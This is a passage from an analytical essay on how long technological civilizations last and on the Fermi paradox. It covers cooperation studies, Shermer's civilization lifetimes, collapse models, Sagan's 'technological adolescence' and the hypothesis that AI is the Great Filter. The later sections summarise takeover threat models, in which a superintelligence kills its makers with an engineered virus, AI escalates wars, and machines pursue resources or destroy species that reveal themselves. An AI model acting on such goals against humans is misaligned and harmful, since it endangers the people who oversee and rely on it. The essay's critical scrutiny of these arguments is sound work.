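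A technological species organized like social insects would not necessarily have peace between nations. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more genetically alike two individuals are than random members of the population, so it averages about zero across a whole species. Ants that sacrifice themselves for their own colony will attack a neighboring one. When single cells evolved into bodies, and insects into colonies, conflict nearly disappeared within each body or colony, but not between them. Social insects therefore support the claim that selection does not produce cooperation across a whole planet. They also suggest that the number of rivals could vary greatly, and a planet with two colonies would need far fewer agreements than one with two hundred states.

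Peace can also spread further than selection would lead us to expect. Argentine ants, which people accidentally brought to Europe, have formed a supercolony that stretches about 6,000 kilometers from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from distant nests are hardly related, but they accept one another because they recognize the same chemical labels. They still fight ants from a second supercolony in Catalonia.

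A larger gap in the argument from selection is that a species can do things selection never favored. Humans do radio astronomy with abilities that evolved for other purposes. The absence of selection among planets shows only that no species has an instinct for planetary cooperation. A species that cooperates on that scale will do so through institutions, and biology alone doesn't determine how well those work.

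Experiments with humans show how much cooperation can vary within one species. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and reported in 2001 that the average offer ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people depended more on markets and on working with others outside their families.

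In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues tested how well students in 16 cities cooperated in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a common fund that benefited the whole group, then pay to punish other members. Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, students often punished those who had contributed more than they had. Humans therefore have no single level of cooperation to project onto other species, and the variation within our species is a reason to expect at least as much between species.

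Human governments have also solved a planetary problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The treaty succeeded partly because the payoffs changed: it restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to comply, and manufacturers were developing substitutes at the time. In the arms race table, a penalty of more than one unit for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did.

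The same governments have done much less about carbon dioxide, which is harder to replace. Since human nature was the same in both cases, the difference must come mainly from costs and available technology. Both could be better or worse on another planet.

A pessimist can reply that a species must solve every such problem, because one failure may destroy it. If its chance of success were 90 percent each time, it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten independent dangers, but only a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty. This is the strongest form of the case against cooperation, but it assumes that many dangers are fatal rather than merely terrible, and that success against one does not make success against the next more likely. Humans have not yet faced a series of such dangers, so we cannot tell from our own history whether earlier successes help with later dangers.

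### Sixty civilizations on one planet

In *Why ET Hasn't Called*, Shermer (2002) tried to enlarge the sample by counting past societies. He was puzzled that astronomers considered L so uncertain when history provides "copious empirical data". He listed 60 civilizations, including eight dynasties of Egypt, six civilizations of Greece, nine dynasties and two republics of China, and six modern states of Europe and America. Their lifespans total 25,234 years, an average of 420.6 years each. The 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged 304.5 years.

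Shermer's values for the other factors of the Drake equation multiply to 0.008 new civilizations a year, so these lifetimes imply 3.36 and 2.44 detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. A lifetime of 50,000 years, which Shermer gives as the average of astronomers' estimates, would imply 400. To explain the short lifetimes, Shermer suggests that our species evolved in bands of 100 to 200 people and may be poorly equipped to survive for long in large populations. He suggests that the same may be true of extraterrestrials.

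The averages are not lifetimes of the kind L measures. Almost none of the 60 civilizations had radio, and the end of a dynasty rarely ended anything that an alien astronomer could have observed. No state's fall on Shermer's list ended civilization on Earth. When one Chinese dynasty replaced another, people continued to farm, write and work metal. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, people in its former territory kept broadcasting.

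Shermer replies to this objection in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?* by arguing that a search for extraterrestrials depends on a particular political and economic entity to start and fund it, so there will be no contact if that entity disappears. This is a fair point about a single project that sends deliberate messages. It is weaker when several states can run such projects or a successor can restart one, and it hardly applies to signs such as waste heat and air pollution, which appear without anyone funding a message.

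Shermer adds that nearly every civilization on Earth has destroyed itself with its own advanced technology. Bostrom finds no human civilization that destroyed itself with its own inventions, although inventions from elsewhere destroyed several, as when European ships and weapons reached the Americas. Shermer's list of how long civilizations lasted can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't record why they ended.

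The apparent decline in lifetimes is also doubtful. The average works out to about 522 years for the 32 earlier civilizations and 304.5 for the later ones. But Shermer counted the ages of surviving states as complete lifetimes, and no civilization founded after the fall of Rome could have been much more than 1,500 years old in 2002.

The 60 societies are not independent cases, a deeper problem that even a perfect list would not fix. They inherited one another's crops, writing and laws, conquered one another and shared a climate. Most importantly, they were all human. If we measured one person's blood pressure 60 times, we would learn a lot about that person but little about how blood pressure varies among people.

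Statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations come from the same group, they provide about as much information about the average of all groups as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations, where ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. The groups here are technological species. If half the variation in how long societies last lies between species, the 60 societies are worth about two independent observations, and 6,000 would still be worth about two. If a tenth of it does, the 60 are worth about nine. Nobody knows ρ, because estimating it would require societies from at least one other species.

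*The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) makes the related objection that someone who gives L a small value out of pessimism about humans is projecting human values onto aliens, which scientists who study possible aliens often warn against. Technological species probably have a wide range of lifetimes, and a tendency to self-destruction may be unique to humans.

According to the same article, a disaster short of extinction need not end a planet's technology for good. Survivors could rebuild, perhaps quickly if they kept some knowledge and equipment, although their civilization might already have used up the resources that are easiest to reach. A civilization that collapsed and rebuilt would be detectable for only part of its life.

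Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate such interruptions. They cite Shermer as evidence that civilizations typically last for centuries, then model ten possible human futures over 1,000 years. In each future, society uses up a stock of resources at a fixed rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of the original stock. They ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The share of time society was active, which they call the duty cycle, ranged from 0.38 to 1.

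These results follow closely from the starting numbers. In Living with the Land, the future with the lowest duty cycle, society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Repeating this dormancy and restart gives 384 active years out of 1,000, almost exactly the simulated average. The two futures that never collapse use up no resources and face no random disasters. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation, and that the assumptions may not apply to other species.

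The model is useful for comparing ways to make a society more resilient. In most of the futures that collapse, slower use of resources and a fuller recovery make the largest difference. The researchers also suggest that interruptions could help explain the Great Silence, but the effect is small. Multiplying L by 0.38 reduces the number of detectable civilizations by a factor of 2.6, while estimates of that number differ by many powers of ten. Because every collapse in the model leads to recovery, it can't be used to estimate how often a collapse is final.

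### Running out of resources or of children

Other authors project a particular human trend onto every species. Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, use a model that Bologna had helped develop for Easter Island. The human population N grows at a rate r toward a limit set by the area of forest R, and people cut down the forest:

dN/dt = rN[1 − N/(βR)]

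dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R₀) − aNR

Here β is the number of people that each square kilometer of forest can support, r′ is how fast forest regrows, R₀ is its original area and a is how fast each person consumes it. In the model, population rises to a peak and then collapses. Bologna and Aquino treat the peak as a point of no return unless technology has advanced far enough by then to save us. They set that level at using the Sun's entire power output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, compared with the roughly 10¹³ we use today. If our energy use grew as fast as computer chips improved under Moore's law, with pauses for economic stagnation, reaching it would take about 180 years on average. They conclude that our chance of avoiding collapse is below 10 percent.

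Much of the pessimism comes from the definition of success, which ignores every intermediate solution, such as planting trees or farming less land. The estimate of the parameter *a* also uses the 2.3 million square kilometers of forest lost between 2000 and 2012 without subtracting the 0.8 million gained over those years. The version of the model that Bologna and Aquino consider most realistic wrongly predicted that population would peak in 2022. The world's population passed eight billion that year and was still growing.

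They extend the result to other civilizations through the principle of mediocrity, by which other planets should have resources on roughly the same scale as ours. The time needed to reach the required technology depends only on the ratio of final to initial energy use. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that we know nothing about how an alien species would fit into its ecosystem. It might not need anything like trees, or might itself be the equivalent of trees. They answer that any intelligent species would exploit every available resource until it reached a crisis.

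Humans have not always overused their resources. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point to the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, whose population did not grow exponentially, and to many societies that managed their resources well for a long time. Where resources did run out, a smaller population often survived. This variation is only limited evidence against a universal law of overuse, because a planet's fate may depend on how its most expansive society behaves.

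Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, predicts the opposite problem, that technological species have too few children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan calculates that if the average settles at 1.35, about 10 million people will remain in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002. At 0.6, only 10,000 would remain by 2434. Dougan expects the same decline in other technological species because they would have few predators, medicine would keep their young alive, they would invent contraception, and prosperity would give them attractive alternatives to raising children.

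Dougan concedes that the argument relies heavily on humans, and considers the fourth reason the most controversial. The forecast also contradicts Bologna and Aquino's, in which a population grows until it has ruined its planet. Both forecasts extrapolate from recent human trends, and they were published six years apart.

Natural selection is a problem for Dougan's forecast too, because groups that continue to have large families will make up a growing share of the population. Suppose a population of 10 billion halves every 50 years, while a subgroup of 10 million doubles. After 250 years each group has a little over 300 million members, and the total grows from then on. This assumes that enough children keep their parents' preference for large families, which they may not. For depopulation to end nearly every technological species, that preference would have to die out in almost every subgroup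 on almost every inhabited planet.

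## Claims that civilizations must grow up to survive

In Dougan's forecast, and in Bologna and Aquino's, nearly every technological species meets a single end. In a more hopeful tradition, a young civilization gains dangerous powers before it has learned to handle them, and then either destroys itself or matures and lasts for a very long time. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage "technological adolescence", and people now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence.

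### From Sagan to Amodei

In 1961 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner estimated that technological civilizations last 6,500 years on average, and gave none of them any chance of lasting indefinitely. Sagan wrote in 1963 that he was publishing his paper on contact between civilizations by starship partly because of von Hoerner's "very pessimistic estimates".

Sagan argued in his 1978 essay *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that a single message from space would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence", because the senders must have done so. He hoped the message might include instructions.

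In *Cosmos*, Sagan (1980) estimated how the number of civilizations in our Galaxy depends on how long they survive. He used a version of the Drake equation whose last factor is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technological civilization. His values for the other factors implied that such civilizations had arisen at some time on a billion planets in our Galaxy. If each lasts a few decades, the fraction is about one in a hundred million, and about ten civilizations exist at any one time. But if 1 percent survive adolescence, Sagan wrote, the fraction rises to one in a hundred and the number of civilizations to ten million.

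Sagan gave no argument for his supposition that 1 percent of civilizations survive. His calculation also assumes, less visibly, that the survivors last about as long as their planets. The fraction he needed is the share of civilizations that survive, multiplied by the share of the planet's lifetime that the survivors fill, and it comes to one in a hundred only if they fill nearly all of it. If a mature civilization still had a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, which is a millionth of a planetary lifetime of ten billion years. The survivors would then add only about ten civilizations to the ten young ones. Sagan's estimate of millions therefore requires mature civilizations to have almost no risk of destroying themselves.

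Sagan later used the phrase in his novel *Contact*. In the film version, the heroine says she would ask the aliens how they managed to "survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself". *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with this scene. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei describes AI as a rite of passage and doubts whether our social and political systems "possess the maturity to wield it". Near the end he imagines that "this same story plays out on thousands of worlds". On each, a species learns to use tools, industrializes, develops nuclear weapons, and then faces its hardest test when it builds machines that think. Amodei believes humanity's odds are good and rejects the view that disaster is inevitable.

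### Three meanings of maturity

"Maturity" can mean technical capacity, wise collective decisions, or simply having survived. The best-known measure of capacity is the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization uses about as much power as is available on a planet, a Type II civilization uses the output of a star, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy. Sagan introduced these types to many general readers in a 1973 book, as Centauri Dreams' *Remembering ‘The Cosmic Connection’* (2007) recalls, and he also proposed values between them. The usual formula is

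K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. For the roughly 10¹³ watts that humans use, K is 0.7.

The formula doesn't measure judgment. A species that doubled its power use to fight a world war would move up the scale by 0.03, while one that wisely decided to stop growing would never move up again. Kardashev set aside the possibility of such a decision by assuming that civilizations have "no inner, inherent limitations on the scales of their activities", as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017).

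Bostrom's term "technological maturity" also refers to capacity. A civilization has reached it when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. In 2013 he listed reaching technological maturity in a permanently and badly flawed way as one kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

A civilization can make a wise decision and still die out. Bangor Daily News (2018) describes computer models of thousands of imaginary planets on which population grows and damages the environment. In many runs, the inhabitants switch to a less harmful source of energy, lose up to 70 percent of their population, and then settle into a steady state. In others, they make the same switch too late, and their population seems to stabilize for a while before falling to zero.

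Whether only mature civilizations survive depends on what "mature" means. If maturity means survival, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how to survive. If it means technical capacity, the claim is doubtful, because new capacities created the danger. If it means wisdom, the claim is interesting but needs evidence. An argument fails if it treats the claim as true by definition and then concludes that civilizations need wisdom to survive.

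Sagan comes close to claiming this in *Cosmos* when he considers whether visitors from an old civilization would be dangerous. He thinks their long survival probably means they "have learned to live with themselves and others". His reasoning has some merit. Suppose one young civilization in a hundred is wise and never destroys itself, while each of the rest has an even chance of doing so every century. After one century, the wise make up 2 percent of the survivors. After ten centuries, they make up 91 percent. A very old civilization therefore probably has some feature that keeps its risk low.

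But the arithmetic doesn't show which feature lets the one civilization in a hundred last. The result is the same if that civilization is ruled by a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, or lives on a planet without uranium and never builds a bomb. A civilization that had learned to live with itself could also last by destroying every rival it met.

Sagan has a better argument about population. He writes that no civilization can reach the stage of interstellar travel unless it limits its numbers, because exponential growth would use up every resource on its home planet. He points out that this holds whatever the peculiarities of a civilization. We can reasonably extend the argument to other species because it rests on arithmetic and the finite size of planets. But it shows only that growth must slow down. Foresight could slow it, but so could famine or the unplanned fall in birth rates that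 Dougan expects.

### No adults to compare

We know adolescence is a stage because we have seen billions of people grow out of it, but nobody has seen a mature civilization. Sagan acknowledged in his 1978 essay that "we have information on the evolution of only one civilization", and that we cannot know its future. Since humanity's technological lifetime is unfinished, we are assuming both that civilizations have an adolescence and that they can grow out of it.

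The analogy also lacks the cause that makes children grow up. A child develops under the control of genes that natural selection has shaped over many generations of ancestors, all of whom lived long enough to reproduce. Selection does not act on whole planets, so we have no biological reason to expect their inhabitants to become more careful as their technology advances. If we took the comparison seriously, we should also expect maturity to lead to old age and death rather than billions of years of safety.

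Calling the stage adolescence also makes it sound safer than it is in Sagan's hopeful calculation, where only 1 percent of civilizations survive. About 99 percent of children who reach the age of ten today will live to be twenty.

Some species might not have an adolescence. An article in Orbiter suggests that a species with hive-like social instincts might easily act together in response to a changing climate, while a species like ours would have to develop new kinds of cooperation. Rival hives could still fight, but if species differ this much at the start, they need not all pass through the same stages in the same order.

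A message from space would settle less than Sagan hoped. A message from an old civilization would refute the claim that no civilization lives long. But by Sagan's figures, ten million mature civilizations would exist alongside about ten young ones, so almost any message would come from a survivor, even though 99 out of every 100 civilizations had died young. The message would therefore show that survival is possible, but would be little evidence of how often it happens.

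### Power without wisdom

Defenders of the image can reply that it is only a vivid way of saying that power can grow faster than the wisdom to use it. Human history provides examples of this, so the claim needs no evidence from other planets. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, but it did not agree with Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963. By then the Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons.

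Most of Amodei's essay depends only on this modest claim. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They might have hostile goals, terrorists might use them, or a dictator might use them to seize power. They might also put everyone else out of work, or change the world so fast that it became unstable. We can assess each of these dangers without knowing whether anyone on another planet has faced it, so Amodei's case would be just as strong without the sentence about thousands of worlds.

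The defence supports the claim that there is a danger, but not the claim that there is a way out. Calling a period adolescence implies that it will end, but power having outrun wisdom does not show that wisdom will catch up. Both might keep growing, with power always ahead.

Surviving a dangerous century gains us far more if the danger then ends. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of destroying itself in every century, forever. We can then expect to complete four more centuries on average. Making this century safe would raise the average only to five, because the same danger would return in the next one. Now suppose humanity is about to grow up, so that the risk is 20 percent this century but one in a thousand in every later century. The average is then 800 centuries, and making this century safe would raise it to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries instead of one.

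In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses this kind of reasoning against people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. To hold both beliefs, they generally have to assume that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, after Sagan's phrase, and Thorstad considers it empirically questionable. The comparison with growing up doesn't support the hypothesis, because it neither identifies a specific mechanism for lowering the risk, such as a defence against engineered diseases or a treaty that countries can enforce, nor gives any reason to think that such a mechanism would keep working.

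### What a wiser civilization would do

Amodei's thousands of worlds all face much the same test as we do, but his company has also claimed that a better civilization would approach it differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its AI model Claude, states that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably build advanced AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure" and greater concern for whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic describes its own strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It accepts full responsibility for its actions, but says that competition, limited time and immature science shape what it can do.

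Both documents date from January 2026, and they are compatible if some of the thousands of worlds are wiser than others. Amodei thinks it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies would go ahead if one held back, and authoritarian countries would go ahead if democratic ones held back. A planet without such rivals might have much more time.

Yudkowsky has made stronger claims of the same type. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that our present situation is "not what a surviving world looks like", because a surviving world would have plans. His earlier book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains why a society full of intelligent people can leave obvious problems unsolved. Decision-makers may gain nothing from deciding well, they may be unable to tell which experts to trust, or a system may be broken in several places at once, so that nobody can improve it alone.

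Nobody has observed the wiser civilization that these claims describe. The claim that such a civilization would be careful with AI may be empty, because it is true by definition if we call a civilization wise for being careful with AI. We need a way to recognize wisdom that doesn't depend on how a civilization handles AI. The source of a claim matters too, because a company racing to build AI has an interest in blaming its circumstances rather than itself.

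Human institutions can provide some of the missing evidence, because they make decisions in very different ways even though their members all belong to one species. If different rules lead similar people to handle the same danger differently, we can predict what would happen if better rules were more widespread. We can then discuss a wiser civilization as a changed version of our own, without knowing anything about aliens.

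Drug regulation shows how this works, and why caution is not the same as wisdom. West Germany allowed the sedative thalidomide on sale in 1957. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Yudkowsky's book describes a case where the same agency's caution may have done harm. Some infants who could not digest food received intravenous nutrition containing soybean oil, and many developed liver disease. European doctors could already use a fish-oil product that appeared to be safer, but the agency did not approve it until 2018. A wiser regulator would have been stricter about thalidomide than West Germany was, and would have approved the fish-oil product sooner than the United States did.

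These comparisons also help separate wisdom from coordination, which Anthropic mentions together. Well-informed governments can still end up in an arms race, and a treaty with inspections might do far more to prevent one than making their leaders wiser. A perfectly coordinated world government could still make a reckless decision. Amodei writes that the outcome will depend on our "character and our determination as a species", but the obstacles he describes are mostly problems of coordination.

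Differences within the AI industry are more direct evidence. Amodei reports that some companies have said they will accept significant commercial costs to stop their models from helping with bioterrorism, and that some legislators have passed safety laws despite political pressure. This suggests that commercial pressure doesn't fully determine what developers do. A more demanding test would rank companies or governments by how well they dealt with earlier hazards, then check whether those with the best records are also the most careful with AI. If they aren't, the description "a wiser civilization" is too vague to use for predicting how that civilization would develop AI.

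Such evidence covers only the kinds of institutions that humans have tried. No government has ever ruled the whole planet, and every regulator has worked in a world of competing states. Institutions also differ in wealth, history and expertise, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. We can be fairly confident that stronger agreements and weaker commercial incentives would lead people to develop AI more cautiously. It is harder to know whether that much caution would be enough for a civilization to survive, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is.

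## The view that artificial intelligence ends most civilizations

Some authors think advanced AI ends nearly all technological civilizations before they become visible across space. If this claim, the AI-as-filter hypothesis, is true, it would explain the Great Silence, and humanity would probably soon meet the same end.

### Garrett's argument

The best-known version comes from a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. The argument has four premises:

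1. Other technological species arise in our Galaxy.
2. All of them develop AI early in their technical history, and later artificial superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than its makers.
3. AI advances faster than the settlement of other planets, so each species still depends on one planet when AI becomes dangerous.
4. AI, or a war fought with its help, then destroys the civilization.

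Garrett concludes that technological civilizations typically last less than 200 years.

AI could destroy a civilization in two ways. Rival groups will probably build AI into their weapons and military decisions well before it is superintelligent. AI acts so quickly that a conflict could grow into a nuclear war nobody intended, which would destroy the machines along with their makers. Later, a superintelligence might have no use for biological beings that take up energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because the machines would gain little from bodies that need so much maintenance.

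Settling a second planet would help because people there could survive a disaster on the first and learn from it. But Garrett expects superintelligence, perhaps within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement in space may take centuries.

The rest is arithmetic with the Drake equation. Garrett takes the three astronomical factors to multiply to about 0.1 and gives the three factors for life, intelligence and technology an optimistic combined value of 0.1. The number of civilizations transmitting radio in the Galaxy is then

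N ≈ 0.01 × L.

If L is 100 to 200 years, N is one or two. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would very likely have missed so few transmitters.

### Where the premises come from

Garrett assumes the first two premises, and no observation supports the first. Baak and Snoek point out that if we leave humanity out of the count, the lack of evidence is consistent with a chance below 10⁻²⁴ of technology arising on a planet. In that case, there may be no other civilizations for AI to destroy.

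The third premise comes from human history. Garrett writes that we know "from our own experience" how fast AI is progressing and how slowly we are spreading into space, and calls this disparity "a pattern that we can expect to be repeated" elsewhere. But our own history could have gone differently. People landed on the Moon in 1969, about half a century before the recent advances in AI, and later progress in human spaceflight depended heavily on budgets. A species on a planet with weaker gravity, or with another habitable planet nearby, might have settled a second world before building advanced AI. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, so faster progress in AI could lead to earlier settlement.

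A second planet might protect a species from a nuclear war or a virus at home, but it would probably be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence, because machines, Garrett thinks, would be especially good at space travel.

Nobody has observed the destruction in the fourth premise. Garrett cites the historian Yuval Harari's view that nothing in history has prepared us for superintelligent machines, and finds it reasonable to apply this to every other biological civilization. Being unprepared is dangerous, but a Great Filter has to destroy almost every civilization that reaches it. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) objects more generally that we know of no physical or biological basis for a single danger that is nearly 100 percent lethal, at the same stage, on virtually every habitable planet.

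On Garrett's own numbers, AI would have to end civilizations almost without exception to leave the Galaxy without old ones. A rate of 0.01 new civilizations a year is one per century, or about 100 million over ten billion years. Suppose one in a million survived AI and then lasted a billion years, while the rest lasted 150 years. The average lifetime L would be about 1,150 years and the number of civilizations N would be about 11 or 12, mostly very old ones that had had plenty of time to cross the Galaxy.

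The value of L is also assumed rather than measured. L is the time between a civilization's first radio transmissions and its destruction by AI, and the scenario's value for it is based closely on human history. We have used radio for about 130 years, and Garrett expects superintelligence within decades. A species that invented computers a thousand years after radio would have a much larger L, even if AI were just as likely to destroy it.

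### Other ways to get the same number

In a discussion of Garrett's paper, Centauri Dreams remarked that we can plug in any number of scenarios that limit a technological society. We can also get the same N with a much less limited lifetime. The table shows N with the biological factors a thousand times smaller, L a thousand times larger, or both.

| Biological factors combined | L in years | N |
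|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Garrett's value) | 150 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 150 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0001 | 150,000 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows predict the same number of civilizations, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. Failing to find any transmitters gives us no reason to prefer many short-lived civilizations to a few long-lived ones. Garrett mentions that biologists often favor values many orders of magnitude below 0.1, so the last row is not an extreme case.

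Radio searches could easily have missed the 1,500 civilizations in the second row too, since in Crawford's example, with 1,000 civilizations, the nearest was several thousand light-years away. The stronger evidence against long-lived civilizations is that none has visibly spread. This is also a problem for the last row, because at that rate about 100,000 civilizations would have arisen over the Galaxy's history. Anyone who thinks long-lived civilizations usually expand would have to assume even smaller values for the biological factors.

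Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, get a different limit on L from the same silence. They assume that about a million planets in the Galaxy are habitable for five billion years each, and that every one produces a technological civilization once. N is then L divided by 5,000, so for N to be at most 1, L can be at most 5,000 years. They consider anywhere from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, which would put the limit at 50,000 years for the lowest number and 500 years for the highest. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the limit with a million planets would be five million years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their figure is an upper bound and not a prediction.

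They also argue that signals from any civilization that broadcast during the past 100,000 years should be reaching us now, but this is true only of signals sent at the right time. From a star 1,000 light-years away, we now receive signals that left 1,000 years ago, so a broadcast that ended 2,000 years ago has already passed us. We can therefore learn less from the silence about short-lived civilizations than this argument suggests.

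Garrett has since shown that the number doesn't require anyone to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, keeps the factor of 0.01 but replaces L with the time τ for which we could detect a civilization's technology:

τ = (1/α) × ln(K₂/K₁)

Here α is the rate at which technology improves, K₁ is the level at which we could first detect it, and K₂ is the level beyond which it works in ways we can't detect. Garrett takes K₂ to be a million times K₁, so technology doubles about 20 times between them. If it doubles every 25 years, a civilization is detectable for about 500 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to five years, that period falls to about 100 years, and N is again about 1. On this account, civilizations may be "abundant and long-lived".

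*SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) lists several things that could lengthen the time a civilization is detectable, including automatic beacons that outlast their builders and societies that choose to stop developing. Garrett still thinks the silence may be due to civilizations being detectable only briefly, rather than being rare. Rapid progress in AI therefore gives an N of about 1 both in a scenario where it destroys nearly all civilizations and in one where it destroys none.

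### Bailey's process of elimination

Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, proposed AI as the filter a year before Garrett's paper. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), written for intelligence analysts, he reaches this hypothesis by ruling out the alternatives. He rejects the idea that Earth or the origin of life is rare, because he thinks it violates the Copernican principle. He considers natural disasters an unlikely filter, partly because a 2019 study put humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Among human-made dangers, he considers climate change slow enough for an intelligent species to respond, and he notes that nuclear weapons are hard to build and that we have survived them so far. That leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, such as AI.

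The elimination doesn't work because, given the observation selection effect, our existence can't show that Earth is typical in having life. Bailey recognizes this kind of effect when he warns that we underestimate asteroid impacts because nobody would be around to study the worst ones, but he doesn't apply it to the origin of life.

The limits on natural extinction are also too loose to rule out a strong natural filter. At the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, only about one species in 100,000 would survive for a million years, though the true risk may be much lower. We have survived nuclear weapons for eighty years, but that observation is also unfinished because we still have them.

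Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals did not last long beside modern humans. He then uses two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share its makers' values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Together, these theses suggest that AI could come into conflict with its makers even without an inherited desire for conquest.

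These claims are about agents in general, so if true, they should hold on other planets. But they predict competition, not who would win it. Bailey concedes that there is no astrobiological evidence that AI is the filter. He says that discovering an artificial intelligence from elsewhere, without any sign of the biological species that built it, would support this view. He also suggests that such machines may now be moving through space and destroying any species that reveals itself. He recommends considering a worldwide moratorium on some kinds of AI research.

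### Civilizations that lose interest in expanding

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might stop civilizations from expanding without destroying them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarizes his argument that civilizations eventually become too complex for their biological members to manage, so they hand over more of their strategic decisions to AI. If the main reasons for spreading across the Galaxy are prestige and romance, he argues, a rational AI adviser will recommend against it.

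Popov's argument avoids one weakness of older theories about aliens who lose interest in space, because it gives a cause. Species may differ in their tastes, but all of them would have reason to want help with complicated decisions. However, being rational doesn't determine what an AI wants. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could be perfectly rational and devoted to spreading its makers' religion to every star. Popov's conclusion that the sky is quiet because AI sees no reason to keep acquiring more also conflicts with instrumental convergence, since resources are useful for almost any goal and most of them are in space. Bailey, by contrast, considers AI dangerous because it does keep acquiring more.

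Ivliev accepts that AI might reject prestige projects but thinks it would still send out backups. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near Earth in nine hours. It could carry scientific records and genomes to a star 100 light-years away in 10,000 years. Ivliev argues that this is rational whenever

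p × V > c,

where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on its survival and its knowledge, and c is the cost of the program. The left side should also include the chance that a backup would work, which nobody knows. But c is so small for an advanced civilization that even a modest chance might be enough, and only a few civilizations need to reach that conclusion for Popov's explanation to fail.

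Ivliev's own explanation is that no old, stable civilization near enough to reach us ever built a machine industry that could maintain and extend itself in space. He estimates, without much confidence, that humanity is 50 to 200 years from building one. AI might stop civilizations from getting that far, but so might war or bad government.

In other theories, AI matters but doesn't kill anyone. Martin Rees and Mario Livio, writing in Scientific American, suggest that biological intelligence may be only a brief stage before machines take over most of the thinking. Dougan expects technological species to die out from having too few children, and thinks their machines will remain tools and stop working once nobody is left to use them. Dougan infers from the silence that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the Galaxy. But machines might be able to build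 copies of themselves without being conscious, and conscious machines might stay on their home planet.

### What each ending would leave behind

These scenarios predict different things about the Galaxy, though people often treat them as one hypothesis in which AI is the Great Filter. The table uses Garrett's rate of one new civilization per century for ten billion years.

| Ending | Biological civilizations alive now | What else would exist | What the silence also requires |
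|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted war | One or two | About 100 million ruined planets | Survivors almost never rebuild and spread |
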